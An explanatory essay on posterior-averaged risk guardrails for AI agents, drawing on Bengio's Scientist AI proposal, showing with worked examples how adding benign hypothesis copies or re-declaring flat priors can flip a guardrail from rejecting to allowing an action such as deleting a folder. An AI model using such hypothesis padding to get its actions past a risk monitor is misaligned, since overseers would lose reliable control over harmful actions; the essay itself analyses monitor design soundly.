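# How splitting or reparameterizing hypotheses changes a posterior-averaged estimate of risk

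## What is posterior-averaged risk, and what counts as one hypothesis?

Posterior-averaged risk is an estimate of how likely an action is to cause harm, used when nobody knows which of several accounts of the world is correct. Each account gives its own probability of harm, and the estimate is the average of these probabilities, with more weight on the accounts that the evidence favours. The method comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them as data come in. In AI safety, a monitoring system could compute this average for every action that an AI agent proposes and block the action when the average is too high.

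Computing the average requires a list of hypotheses and a weight for each. The arithmetic is easy, but it is much less clear where the weights should come from and whether they would change if someone wrote the list differently.

### From hypotheses to a probability of harm

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's servers asks to delete an old folder. The access logs for the past month show no program opening it. Perhaps nothing uses the folder any more, and deleting it is almost harmless. Or perhaps a billing program opens it once a quarter, last ran just before the logs begin, and will fail on its next run if the folder is gone.

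Each of these is a hypothesis: a complete account of how the data arise, which also gives a probability of harm for each action. Realistic hypotheses need far more detail than one sentence holds. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposes writing them as computer programs, because programs can represent any computable function. The weight of a hypothesis before the data is its prior. Its likelihood is the probability it gives to the data, and its posterior is its weight afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the three. Multiply each prior by the matching likelihood, then divide by the total so that the weights sum to one:

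P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) ÷ Σ P(h′) × P(D | h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, D is the data, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ on the list. Suppose both hypotheses about the folder start with a prior of 0.5. The billing hypothesis puts the last run just before the logs begin, so it gives a silent month a probability of 1, as the other hypothesis does. The likelihoods are equal, so the posteriors stay at 0.5 each. If the billing hypothesis instead left open which month of the quarter the program runs in, it would give a silent month a probability of two thirds, and the posteriors would be 0.4 for the billing hypothesis and 0.6 for the other.

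The posterior-averaged risk of an action a is then

R(a) = Σ P(h | D) × P(harm | a, h)

Suppose deletion has a 0.001 probability of causing harm under the benign hypothesis and a 0.5 probability under the dangerous one. If each hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.5, the posterior-averaged risk is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2505.

A guardrail is a check that rejects an action when its estimated probability of harm is too high. With a harm limit, C, of 0.05, the guardrail rejects the deletion, whose posterior-averaged probability of harm is 0.2505. The dangerous hypothesis contributes all but 0.0005 of that average, so the decision depends almost entirely on that hypothesis's posterior weight. If that weight fell from 0.5 to below about 0.098, the average would drop below the limit and the agent could delete the folder.

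Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) call this check the posterior predictive guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* and explain its weakness by analogy with a committee. The members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. Averaging their predictions gives each member an equal vote, which works well if the majority agrees with the member who is right but can fail if that member is in the minority. Their alternative is to use the prediction of the most alarming member who is still credible. In its thresholded form, this means taking the highest probability of harm predicted by any hypothesis that passes a plausibility threshold, α. With α at 0.05, both hypotheses about the folder pass, the maximum is 0.5, and the deletion fails this test too.

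### The Scientist AI proposal

The main current proposal for such a guardrail comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit with CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). LawZero's central project is "Scientist AI", a system that estimates the probability that statements are true and has no goals of its own.

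*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the programme. A world model generates theories that explain the observations and weights them by their posterior probability. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Enumerating every theory is infeasible, so a neural network would approximate the average. One intended use is to screen the actions of other AI systems and reject any whose estimated risk exceeds a set limit.

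They favor averaging because ordinary training can settle on a single explanation when many fit the data equally well, and so produce confident mistakes. If two explanations are equally good and only one predicts harm, they want the system to report the overall probability of harm instead of arbitrarily choosing one explanation. The folder example is a numerical version of this case. This seems right as an argument against picking a single explanation, but it assumes that someone has already established that there are two explanations, and not three or thirty.

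*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) followed in July 2026 with a formal version. It describes a Predictor trained to match the Bayesian posterior. The training loss reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior probability given a fixed dataset. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm if the system releases the answer and the probability of the same harm if it withholds the answer. The guardrail compares the two in log-odds. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it doesn't. If the first estimate exceeds the second by at least a set amount in log-odds, the system returns a "no prediction" symbol.

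LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example. A user asks whether a procedure will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and the system withholds the figure.

A rule on the rise in log-odds and a fixed limit on probability can disagree. Suppose withholding an answer leaves a 0.001 chance of harm. An answer that raises the chance to 0.01 adds about 2.3 to the log-odds (in natural logarithms), and one that raises it to 0.2505 adds about 5.8. A log-odds limit of 2 would stop both, while a fixed limit of 0.05 would let the first through. Where harm is already likely, the disagreement runs the other way. An answer that moves the chance from 0.30 to 0.34 adds only 0.18 and goes out, because the rule counts only what the answer contributes. That makes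 sense if withholding is the cautious option, which Bengio and colleagues state as an assumption. (They write their log-odds limit as α, the letter that the 2024 paper uses for the plausibility threshold. Below, α always means the plausibility threshold.)

Even after the change of scale, the comparison depends on how hypotheses are weighted, because both of its probabilities are posterior ones. The paper's main theorem does not remove this dependence. It bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor, but it uses the posterior to measure danger. The paper leaves open whether the posterior gives the relevant hazards enough weight, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise presents the result as a formal case resting on assumptions. If the posterior gave a danger too little weight because of how the hypotheses were listed, a perfectly trained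 Predictor would reproduce the error.

### When are two hypotheses the same?

The posterior starts from the prior's weights, so it depends on what the prior assigns weight to. The 2025 proposal uses a prior that favors simplicity. A theory's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down, so ten extra bits divide its weight by 1,024. The 2026 paper calls for a prior that is "broad and epistemically neutral" and gives the same kind of rule as an example. But the number of bits depends on the language used to write the theory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the choice of language matters, and that it remains open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough about the choice of theories. The 2026 paper also notes that many different programs can implement the same causal model.

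The 2024 paper contains two different answers to what counts as one hypothesis. Its first set of results covers data that arrive as independent draws from one fixed source. There, Bengio and colleagues require all theories to be distinct, meaning that no two may assign the same probabilities to the observations, so theories that make the same predictions count as one hypothesis. This requirement is needed for the result that the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory. If the list held the true theory twice, no amount of data could separate the two entries, and they would keep sharing the posterior weight in the ratio of their priors.

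The second set of results drops the assumption of independent draws, and a footnote also drops the requirement that the theories be distinct. A hypothesis is now an entry in an indexed list of theories. The prior gives weight to the indices, and two indices may point to the same theory.

In their experiment, an agent chooses among ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. The average reward of an action depends on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones that marks which features earn reward. The agent begins with a count-based prior, which gives equal weight to every hypothesis on the list, here all 1,024 possible strings. They note in another footnote that different strings may stand for the same rewards. Suppose two features occur in the same actions. There are four ways to fill in their two digits but only three patterns of reward (neither feature earns reward, one does, or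 both do), and the middle pattern gets half of the weight instead of a third because two strings produce it.

In that experiment the extra weight is correct. The experimenters drew the hidden string at random from all 1,024, so the middle pattern comes up twice as often as either of the others. Giving each entry equal weight is right when the truth was drawn uniformly from those entries. An AI system reasoning about servers or toxins can't assume that it was, and its list may contain two entries only because someone described one possibility in two ways.

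It would also be unsafe to merge every pair of hypotheses that fit the data so far equally well. The two hypotheses about the folder fit the logs equally well but disagree completely about the danger. Bengio and colleagues give a more troubling pair, in which the harm variable tracks whether harm has occurred in one hypothesis and whether a sensor has recorded harm in the other. As long as the sensor works, the two make identical predictions, and their posterior probabilities keep the ratio of their priors. They predict differently only when the recording fails, which could be when someone needs the warning. So two entries are copies only if they agree about all possible data and about the harm of every action.

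### Four ways to change the list

An added-weight copy is a duplicate hypothesis that receives its own full weight, which raises the total weight on hypotheses of its kind. In the folder case, someone might replace "nothing uses the folder" with two entries, one in which the company retired the old program and another in which it moved the program to a different server. Both predict silent logs and a 0.001 probability of harm. A count-based prior now gives each of the three entries one third, so the benign share rises from one half to two thirds with no new log data.

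The same two entries could instead share the original hypothesis's weight, with 0.25 each. This is a shared-weight split, which divides one hypothesis into parts whose weights sum to the original weight.

Dividing a hypothesis is a refinement when the parts differ in what they predict. Suppose a forecaster replaces "rain, 40%" with "drizzle, 30%" and "downpour, 10%". The total chance of rain is unchanged, but only a downpour is likely to flood a cellar, and an hour of watching the sky may favour one part over the other. A refinement can divide the original weight among the parts, as the forecaster's does, or a count-based rule can give each part the full weight of a separate hypothesis.

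Reparameterization applies to hypotheses that form a continuum and so can't be counted individually. It means describing the same hypotheses by a different quantity, such as the logarithm of a rate instead of the rate. Suppose we know only that a 100-kilometre drive takes between one and two hours, so its average speed is between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour. If we spread the weight evenly over the duration, the chance that the drive takes less than an hour and a half is one half. If we spread it evenly over the speed, that chance is two thirds, because the drive only needs an average speed above about 67 kilometres an hour. Both methods seem a fair way to express ignorance, but they give different probabilities for the same event.

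None of the four changes adds evidence, so a reliable estimate of risk should not change when someone makes one of them. The average and the thresholded maximum may be affected by different changes, because the average depends on the total weight of each kind of hypothesis, while the maximum depends on which individual entries have enough weight to pass α.

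## When does copying or splitting a benign hypothesis change the average?

In the folder example, replacing "nothing uses the folder" with two full-weight entries raised the benign share from one half to two thirds. The same reasoning applies to any number of entries.

Suppose the list holds one dangerous hypothesis and k copies of a benign one, and a count-based prior gives all k + 1 entries the same weight. Write h_D for the probability of harm under the dangerous hypothesis and h_B for the probability of harm under the benign one. (With these subscripts, h stands for a probability of harm and not for a hypothesis.) Let λ be the likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood of the dangerous hypothesis divided by that of the benign one. The equal priors cancel in Bayes' rule, so the dangerous entry has a posterior weight proportional to λ, and each benign copy has one proportional to 1. Dividing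 by the total gives

R = (λ·h_D + k·h_B) ÷ (λ + k)

For the folder, λ is 1, h_D is 0.5 and h_B is 0.001. The harm limit C is 0.05, as before.

| Benign entries (k) | Posterior of the dangerous hypothesis | Posterior-averaged risk | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2505 | rejects |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.1673 | rejects |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.0509 | rejects |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.0464 | allows |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0060 | allows |
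| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | allows |

The tenth benign entry reverses the decision, although nobody has looked at another log.

Rearranging the formula shows how many entries it takes to get an action through. When C lies between h_B and h_D, the guardrail allows the action once

k ≥ λ × (h_D − C) ÷ (C − h_B)

The right-hand side is about 9.2 for the folder, so ten entries are needed. A stricter limit of 0.01 would require 55. Evidence for the dangerous hypothesis raises the number in proportion, so data favouring it by 100 to 1 would raise the number to 919 at the original limit. If C is below h_B, no number of copies is enough, because the average never falls below h_B.

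Copies of the dangerous hypothesis raise the average, but at most to 0.5, about double the starting value. Ten dangerous entries and one benign entry, for example, give 0.4546. Benign copies can divide the starting value by as much as 250.

### Copies as phantom evidence

A Bayes factor is the number by which evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses. With k benign copies, the posterior odds of danger against safety are λ:k instead of λ:1. The copies therefore have the same effect as evidence with a Bayes factor of k against the dangerous hypothesis. One bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds, so 1,024 copies shift them by ten bits without any new evidence.

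Under a different dangerous hypothesis, a program would open the folder in a random half of all months. Each month without an opening would then halve the odds of danger, so ten in a row would supply ten bits of evidence against it. The same ten bits can come from splitting the benign hypothesis by ten yes-or-no details that have no bearing on harm, such as whether the retired program had a graphical interface or whether its programmer still works at the company. Listing every combination as a separate benign hypothesis produces 1,024 entries, so each irrelevant detail counts as one bit.

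By a common convention, a Bayes factor above 20 counts as strong evidence. Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010) note in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, a paper on models of brain-imaging data, that with two models and equal priors, a Bayes factor this large puts the favoured model's posterior above 0.95. For the folder, twenty benign copies also bring the benign total above 0.95, to 20/21, or about 0.952.

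Phantom evidence can also outweigh real evidence. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) describes data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and eight candidate models, which are bell curves of the same width centred on 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. The nearest candidate is the one centred on 3. If fifteen observations average 3.4, they favour it over the candidate centred on 4 by a factor of about 4.5. The paper points out that listing the second candidate twice is equivalent to doubling its prior. Five listings would therefore put it ahead of the better model. (The paper adds that a second listing doubles the final weight. Strictly, it doubles the odds, since a weight of 0.6 can't become 1.2.)

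A faster-growing version of this effect occurs in regression, where each choice of which variables to include counts as a separate model. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) considers a list in which k of the variables are identical. There are 2^k − 1 ways to include at least one of these clones, all equivalent for prediction, and only one way to include none. Giving every model equal prior weight therefore multiplies the Bayes factor in favour of the cloned variable by 2^k − 1. With ten clones, the multiplier is 1,023 and the prior probability that the variable belongs in the model is 0.999.

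The data may be unable to undo this. Under the prior on effect sizes in that analysis, n observations can never produce a Bayes factor below 1 ÷ √(1 + n) for the variable, even if it has no relation to the outcome. A hundred observations can therefore lower the variable's odds by a factor of about ten at most, while four clones raise them by a factor of 15. Even a million observations can lower the odds by a factor of only about 1,000, which ten clones are enough to offset. In both cases, the variable's posterior probability is above one half whatever the data were.

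George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, observes that when redundant models are added to a list with equal weights, the posterior of every model falls but the odds between any two stay the same. Comparing entries in pairs would therefore not reveal the problem. With 99 benign entries, the dangerous hypothesis is still exactly as probable as any one of them, but its posterior is 0.01. FitzGerald, Hämmerer and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison*, call this fall by its usual name, "model dilution", and note that it affects the true model too.

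Enough data will outweigh any prior when the hypotheses predict different data. Ten more bits of evidence for the danger, for example, would cancel the effect of 1,024 benign copies. But the two hypotheses about the folder predict the same log entries until the next billing run, which is also when the harm would occur. Until then, λ stays at 1 and the factor of k remains.

### When splitting changes nothing

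A shared-weight split leaves the average where it was, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let the benign hypothesis have prior P and likelihood L. Divide it into parts with shares w₁, w₂ and so on, which sum to 1, and let every part keep the same likelihood and the same probability of harm. Part i then adds

w_i × P × L × h_B

to the top of the average and w_i × P × L to the bottom. Summing over the parts gives P × L × h_B and P × L, exactly what the undivided hypothesis contributed. It makes no difference how many parts there are or how unequal their shares.

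Copying every hypothesis equally often also has no effect, even when each copy brings its own full weight. With m dangerous entries and k benign ones, the average is

R = (m·λ·h_D + k·h_B) ÷ (m·λ + k)

and only the ratio of k to m matters. If m equals k, both cancel and the formula returns to its original form. So the irrelevant details about the retired program do damage only because nobody wrote out ten equally irrelevant details about the billing program.

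A list can easily be uneven in this way. George's example has one distinctive variable and a group of near-identical ones. He argues that a reasonable prior would give a probability of one quarter to each of four cases: neither kind matters, only the distinctive variable matters, only the group matters, or both matter. With ten variables in the group, equal weight per model instead gives just under one half to each of the two cases that involve the group. It gives 1/2,048 to the case in which only the distinctive variable matters, which nearly rules that case out before any data are seen.

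Splitting a hypothesis can change which single hypothesis leads, even when the total for each kind of hypothesis stays the same. Penny and colleagues describe seventeen experimental subjects, of whom seven favour one model and ten favour a second. If a third model that closely resembles the second is added, four of those ten might favour it instead. The first model would then lead the second by seven to six, although the two similar models would still have ten subjects between them. This kind of reversal does not affect the average, because the average uses only the totals.

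### Refinement and real learning

The proof above requires the parts to be identical. In a refinement they differ, and the average stays the same only if the original hypothesis summarized them accurately.

Suppose the benign hypothesis about the folder covers two situations. In the first, which has a share of 0.9, nobody will need the files and deletion can do no harm. In the second, which has a share of 0.1, an auditor may ask for them next year, and deletion has a 0.01 probability of causing harm. Both predict silent logs. The probability of harm under the benign hypothesis is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, the figure used so far. If we split the hypothesis into these two parts, with priors of 0.45 and 0.05, and keep the dangerous hypothesis at 0.5, the average is still 0.2505.

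Giving all three hypotheses equal weight lowers the average to (0 + 0.01 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.17. Nearly all of the drop comes from the rise in total benign weight from one half to two thirds. If the two benign parts split their original half evenly, at 0.25 each, the average moves only to 0.2525. It moves at all because the auditor's case now gets more weight than it should. The way weight is divided within a group matters more when its members differ widely in how dangerous they are.

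The conditions for an unchanged average are slightly different for likelihood and for harm. If part i has share w_i, likelihood L_i and probability of harm h_i, the undivided hypothesis must have

likelihood = Σ w_i × L_i

harm = Σ w_i × L_i × h_i ÷ Σ w_i × L_i

A hypothesis's likelihood averages the likelihoods of its parts, weighted by their shares before the data, while its probability of harm is weighted by their shares after the data. If the auditor had an even chance of opening the folder last month, a silent log would count against the part of the hypothesis that includes the auditor. The undivided hypothesis would then have a likelihood of 0.95 and a probability of harm of about 0.00053. Someone who kept the old figures of 1 and 0.001 would see the average change when they split the hypothesis, because the split would correct those inaccurate figures.

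Even when a benign hypothesis's total prior weight is fixed, the way that weight is divided among its parts can change the average. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of a model that predicts measurements around an unknown centre, where the actual measurements all lie close to zero. Widening the prior for the centre from a standard deviation of 10 to 100 divides the likelihood of the whole model by roughly ten, because it moves most of the model's prior weight to centres far from the data. If this happened to a benign hypothesis, the estimated risk would go up, since parts that fit the data badly would take prior weight from parts that fit it well.

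Thinking of a new variant can also change the average for a good reason, if the variant explains something that the original hypotheses left as a coincidence. Suppose the logs also record that someone transferred the folder to an archive account. Both original hypotheses give this a probability of 0.01. Then an engineer suggests that the company may have archived the folder when it retired the old program, which would give the transfer a probability of 0.5. If this variant takes a tenth of the benign hypothesis's weight, the benign likelihood rises from 0.01 to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, and the average falls from 0.2505 to 0.0733.

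Under a count-based prior, the same variant would join the list as a third entry with full weight, and the average would fall to 0.0106, low enough for the guardrail to allow the deletion. Part of that fall comes from learning from the data, and part comes from adding an entry to the list. The second part can be detected by computing the average before any data. This average stays at 0.2505 when the variant takes a tenth of the existing benign weight, but drops to 0.167 when the variant gets its own full weight.

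The tenth has to be a share that someone would have given the variant before knowing about the transfer, and the test doesn't check this. An engineer who invents a variant to fit the logs and then gives it most of the benign weight will pass the test and still overstate the case for safety.

### Is the prior at fault?

One could object that the whole problem comes from a prior that nobody believed, so none of this counts against averaging. Someone who believes that the folder is equally likely to be safe or dangerous will not change her mind because a colleague describes the safe case in ten ways. She will divide the 0.5 she gave the safe case among the ten descriptions, and by the proof for shared-weight splits, her estimate will stay the same.

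*The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* makes a similar point about regression with cloned variables, using a set of highly correlated genes as an example. If a researcher believes that each of ten genes independently has an even chance of belonging in the model, then at least one almost certainly belongs, and the ordinary average is correct. A researcher who gives the whole group an even chance should get roughly the answer that a single gene would give. Both researchers have the same list of models, so the list can't determine which of them is right. Yao states the condition explicitly, that averaging is optimal when the true model is on the list and performance is judged over cases drawn from the prior.

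The objection also shows why banning all extra weight would be a mistake. Ten separate ways for a folder to be harmless may make harmlessness more likely, just as ten lottery tickets give a better chance than one. The extra weight was correct in the Bayesian oracle experiment for this reason.

This account of where the error enters seems right. Given the priors, the likelihoods and the probabilities of harm, the average does not depend on k, the number of copies. The number of copies can affect the average only through a rule that sets the weights based on how many hypotheses are listed.

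In practice, however, the prior often comes from a rule. Bickel (2020), in *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam's Razors*, describes default priors as ones that an algorithm determines automatically, "as opposed to representing the beliefs of one or more people". For averaging over models, he writes, the most common default is equal probability for each. George adds that people often treat this choice as a natural way to represent ignorance. When an automated system generates thousands of hypotheses, it is even less likely that anyone has a considered belief about each one, so the system's designers need some formula for the weights. If that formula depends on the number of entries, the average will too, even if the averaging step itself adds no such dependence.

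This reply applies in full to count-based priors, but less to the simplicity prior that Bengio and colleagues suggest for Scientist AI, in which every extra bit of description halves a theory's weight. Ten irrelevant yes-or-no details take about ten bits to specify, so each detailed version weighs 1/1,024 as much as the plain one, and all 1,024 together weigh as much as the plain version alone. If the plain version also stays on the list, the benign total doubles, whereas a count-based prior would multiply it by 1,025. This leaves one phantom bit instead of ten, and the folder's average is 0.1673, still well above the limit.

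A prior that penalizes longer descriptions does not correct for copies that take no extra bits. Bengio and colleagues (2026) mention two causal models of an object's mass, one that derives pounds from kilograms and one that does the reverse. The two models are indistinguishable within their framework, and neither description is obviously longer. George and others have proposed priors that correct for redundancy more directly.

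The formal design in the 2026 paper also differs from the lists considered so far. The copy formula adds the weights of the entries because it assumes that exactly one entry is true. Bengio and colleagues instead treat each causal model as a statement that can be true or false, and they let several be true at once, including programs that differ in wording but mean the same thing. If two statements are true in exactly the same possible worlds, a probability distribution over worlds gives them the same probability, and the second wording adds no further probability.

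The simplicity prior, however, gives weight to descriptions, and these weights must be converted into probabilities of worlds. Adding up the weights of equivalent programs as if they were rival hypotheses would let copies change the average again. Avoiding this requires knowing which programs are equivalent. Bengio and colleagues say that equivalence can be subtle and that the system will have to learn to recognize it.

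## How does the choice of parameter change the average when hypotheses form a continuum?

A count-based prior needs a list of separate hypotheses to count, but some hypotheses differ only in a number that can take any value in a range. Suppose the agent wants to restart a server, and the only unknown is how often a restart causes harm. Each possible harm rate θ is a hypothesis that every restart independently has probability θ of causing harm.

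Nobody can give equal weight to each of infinitely many rates, so the usual substitute is a flat prior, which gives equal weight to intervals of equal length. But as with the 100-kilometre drive, intervals that have equal length when measured in one quantity need not have equal length in another.

### Carrying a density over

A continuous prior is a probability density, which gives the probability per unit of length. The probability of an interval is the area under the density over that interval. If the harm rate lies between 0.0001 and 0.1 and the prior is flat, the density is 1 ÷ 0.0999, or about 10.01, throughout that range. A density can exceed 1 because it isn't a probability. The probability that the rate is between 0.01 and 0.02 is 10.01 × 0.01, or about 0.1.

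Now describe the same hypotheses by the natural logarithm of the rate, φ = ln θ. A step of 0.01 in φ changes the rate by about 1%, which is 0.0005 if the rate is 0.05 but only 0.000005 if the rate is 0.0005. Equal steps in φ therefore cover very unequal stretches of θ. If the same hypotheses are to keep the same weight, the density has to make up for this:

q(φ) = p(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

Here p is the density over rates and q is the density over their logarithms. The factor |dθ/dφ|, called the Jacobian, equals θ, so the flat density of 10.01 becomes 10.01 × θ, which is a thousand times higher at the top of the range than at the bottom.

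With the density carried over in this way, the average can't move. The posterior-averaged risk of the next restart is

R = ∫ θ × p(θ) × L(θ) dθ ÷ ∫ p(θ) × L(θ) dθ

where L(θ) is the likelihood. Changing the coordinate replaces p(θ) dθ with q(φ) dφ in both integrals, and the Jacobian makes these equal. The likelihood needs no factor of its own, because it stays the same when a hypothesis receives a new label. This is the continuous counterpart of a shared-weight split.

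### Declaring "flat" afresh

The average does move if someone switches to the logarithm and then declares the prior flat again. When the prior is flat in the rate, the average before any data is the midpoint of the range, 0.05005. When it is flat in the logarithm, the density over φ is 1 ÷ ln(1,000), which corresponds to a density over rates of about 0.145 ÷ θ. The average is then

0.0999 ÷ ln(1,000) ≈ 0.0145

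With the harm limit of 0.05, the guardrail narrowly rejects the restart under the first prior and easily allows it under the second. The two priors differ mainly in how much weight they give to the highest rates. Rates above 0.01 have a probability of 0.90 if the prior is flat in the rate, but only one third if it is flat in the logarithm, because that prior gives each factor of ten the same weight.

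An engineer could also use the average number of restarts per harmful event, 1/θ, much as safety statistics give the distance driven per accident. This number ranges from 10 to 10,000. A flat prior over it gives an average rate of 0.0007, about 72 times lower than the average from a flat prior over rates.

The same problem arises when a computer uses a finite list of rates. A thousand evenly spaced rates with equal weights approximate a prior that is flat in the rate. If each rate is instead a fixed multiple of the one before, equal weights approximate a prior that is flat in the logarithm of the rate. In *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Kass and Wasserman (1996) make the general point that the paradox of dividing a finite list in different ways is the finite version of the problem of choosing a parameter.

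Requiring a flat prior also does little to narrow the choice, because any smooth prior that is positive throughout the range is flat in some coordinate. That coordinate assigns to each rate the prior probability that the true rate lies below it. If the coordinate isn't specified, a flat prior can give any average between 0.0001 and 0.1.

### The puzzle of the wine and the water

Philosophers know this difficulty as a problem for the principle of indifference, which holds that we should believe outcomes equally if we have no grounds for preferring one to another. In a famous puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises, a glass contains a mixture of water and wine. In the version in Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2.

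Suppose the ratio of water to wine in a glass lies between 1/2 and 2. If we spread our belief evenly over that ratio, the chance that the glass holds more wine than water is one third, because the interval from 1/2 to 1 is a third of the range. But the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and if we spread our belief evenly over that ratio instead, the chance is two thirds.

One response is to look for a prior that treats both descriptions alike. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns the problem into itself, so the density p should have the same form for both ratios. With the Jacobian included, this means that

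p(1/x) ÷ x = x × p(x)

A density proportional to 1/x, which is flat in the logarithm of the ratio, satisfies the equation and gives the sensible answer of one half. However, Norton points out that many other densities also satisfy it, since we can choose any shape between 1 and 2 and the equation then determines the rest. These densities all give one half for this question but can give different answers to others, such as the probability that the ratio of water to wine exceeds 1.5. Von Mises's original puzzle, in which that ratio lies between 1 and 2, also lacks the symmetry.

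The same idea narrows the choice of prior even less for harm rates. If a rate θ can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, swapping the labels "harm" and "no harm" replaces θ with 1 − θ. A prior that is flat in the rate and one that is flat in the log-odds both stay the same after this swap, so the symmetry doesn't determine which to use.

Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, argues that a probability has meaning only relative to the set of possibilities that contains the event, so probabilities of one third and two thirds do not contradict each other. That may remove the paradox, but a guardrail that obtained both numbers would still have to make one decision.

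In *Indifference*, van Fraassen goes further and concludes that neither the principle of indifference nor any other logical ground determines a unique probability. His example is a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. The chance that an edge is at most 1 centimetre is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether we spread belief evenly over edge length, face area or volume.

Norton keeps the principle but gives up the assumption that a probability distribution can represent ignorance. In his account, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every outcome that could be true or false, and in each of its parts. These degrees of belief are consistent, but they don't add like probabilities, so they can't be used as weights in an average. He also doubts that finding a privileged description would resolve the paradox, because the paradox would return for anyone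 who didn't know why that description was privileged.

Van Fraassen's conclusion seems hard to avoid for a guardrail that needs a number. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller prove a related result, that methods that go beyond strict deduction must depend somewhat on how the problem is described. But a designer can adopt a rule that gives the same prior whichever coordinate is used.

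### Jeffreys' prior

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed such a rule in 1946. It uses the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the data respond to a small change in the parameter. If f(x | θ) is the probability of an observation x, the Fisher information is the expected value

I(θ) = E[(d ln f(x | θ) / dθ)²]

taken over the observations that θ would produce. Jeffreys made the prior density proportional to the square root of I(θ).

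For a single restart, ln f is ln θ if harm occurs and ln(1 − θ) if it doesn't. The slopes are 1/θ and −1/(1 − θ). Squaring them and weighting them by the probabilities θ and 1 − θ gives

I(θ) = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1 ÷ (θ(1 − θ))

so Jeffreys' prior is proportional to 1 ÷ √(θ(1 − θ)).

To see why the coordinate makes no difference, take any new coordinate φ. By the chain rule, the slope of ln f with respect to φ is the slope with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. Squaring and averaging gives

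I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)²

and taking the square root gives

√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

The last factor is the Jacobian. Applying Jeffreys' rule directly to φ therefore gives the same prior as applying it to θ and converting the density to φ. If φ is the log-odds of θ, dθ/dφ is θ(1 − θ), and both methods give a density for φ proportional to √(θ(1 − θ)).

Jeffreys' prior gives equal weight to intervals that the data can resolve equally well. The interval from 0.001 to 0.01 gets as much weight as the one from 0.50 to about 0.57, which is more than seven times as long. Restricted to the range from 0.0001 to 0.1, the prior gives an average risk of 0.035, which is between the two flat priors' averages of 0.050 and 0.0145.

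Kass and Wasserman note that other rules are also invariant, so invariance doesn't make this prior uniquely correct. They also note that Jeffreys himself came to regard priors as conventions, which scientists could settle by international agreement, like units of measurement. An invariant convention lets two engineers who use different coordinates reach the same estimate, but their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is accurate.

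### A hundred uses without harm

Suppose the agent has now restarted the server 100 times without harm, and the rate could initially have been anything from 0 to 1. Three common priors for this problem have densities of the form

θ^(u − 1) × (1 − θ)^(v − 1)

Both u and v are 1 for the flat prior, 1/2 for Jeffreys' prior and 0 for the prior that is flat in the log-odds. Observing r harmful events in n uses multiplies the density by θ^r × (1 − θ)^(n − r). When the posterior exists, its mean is

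(u + r) ÷ (u + v + n)

This mean is also the posterior-averaged risk of the next use. With r = 0 and n = 100, the flat prior gives 1/102, or 0.0098, and Jeffreys' prior gives 0.5/101, or 0.0050.

The prior that is flat in the log-odds gives no posterior average. Near zero, its posterior density behaves like 1/θ, so rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001 carry about as much weight as rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, and the same is true of every smaller tenfold range. The total weight is therefore infinite and cannot be scaled to one, which makes the posterior improper.

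A programmer could avoid the infinity by ruling out rates below some minimum. With a minimum of one in a million, the average is 0.0012, and with a minimum of one in a trillion it is 0.00045. A hundred restarts can't show which minimum is right. Kass and Wasserman warn more generally that a very wide but proper prior tends to have the same problems as the improper one it replaces.

The flat prior and Jeffreys' prior both have proper posteriors, but more harm-free data do not bring their estimates together in relative terms. After n uses without harm, the ratio of the flat estimate to Jeffreys' estimate is

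[1 ÷ (n + 2)] ÷ [0.5 ÷ (n + 1)] = 2(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Before any data, the ratio is 1 because both priors give an average of 0.5. It rises to 1.83 after ten harm-free uses and 1.98 after a hundred, and tends to 2. So the relative disagreement comes from the harm-free record, and a longer record never removes it.

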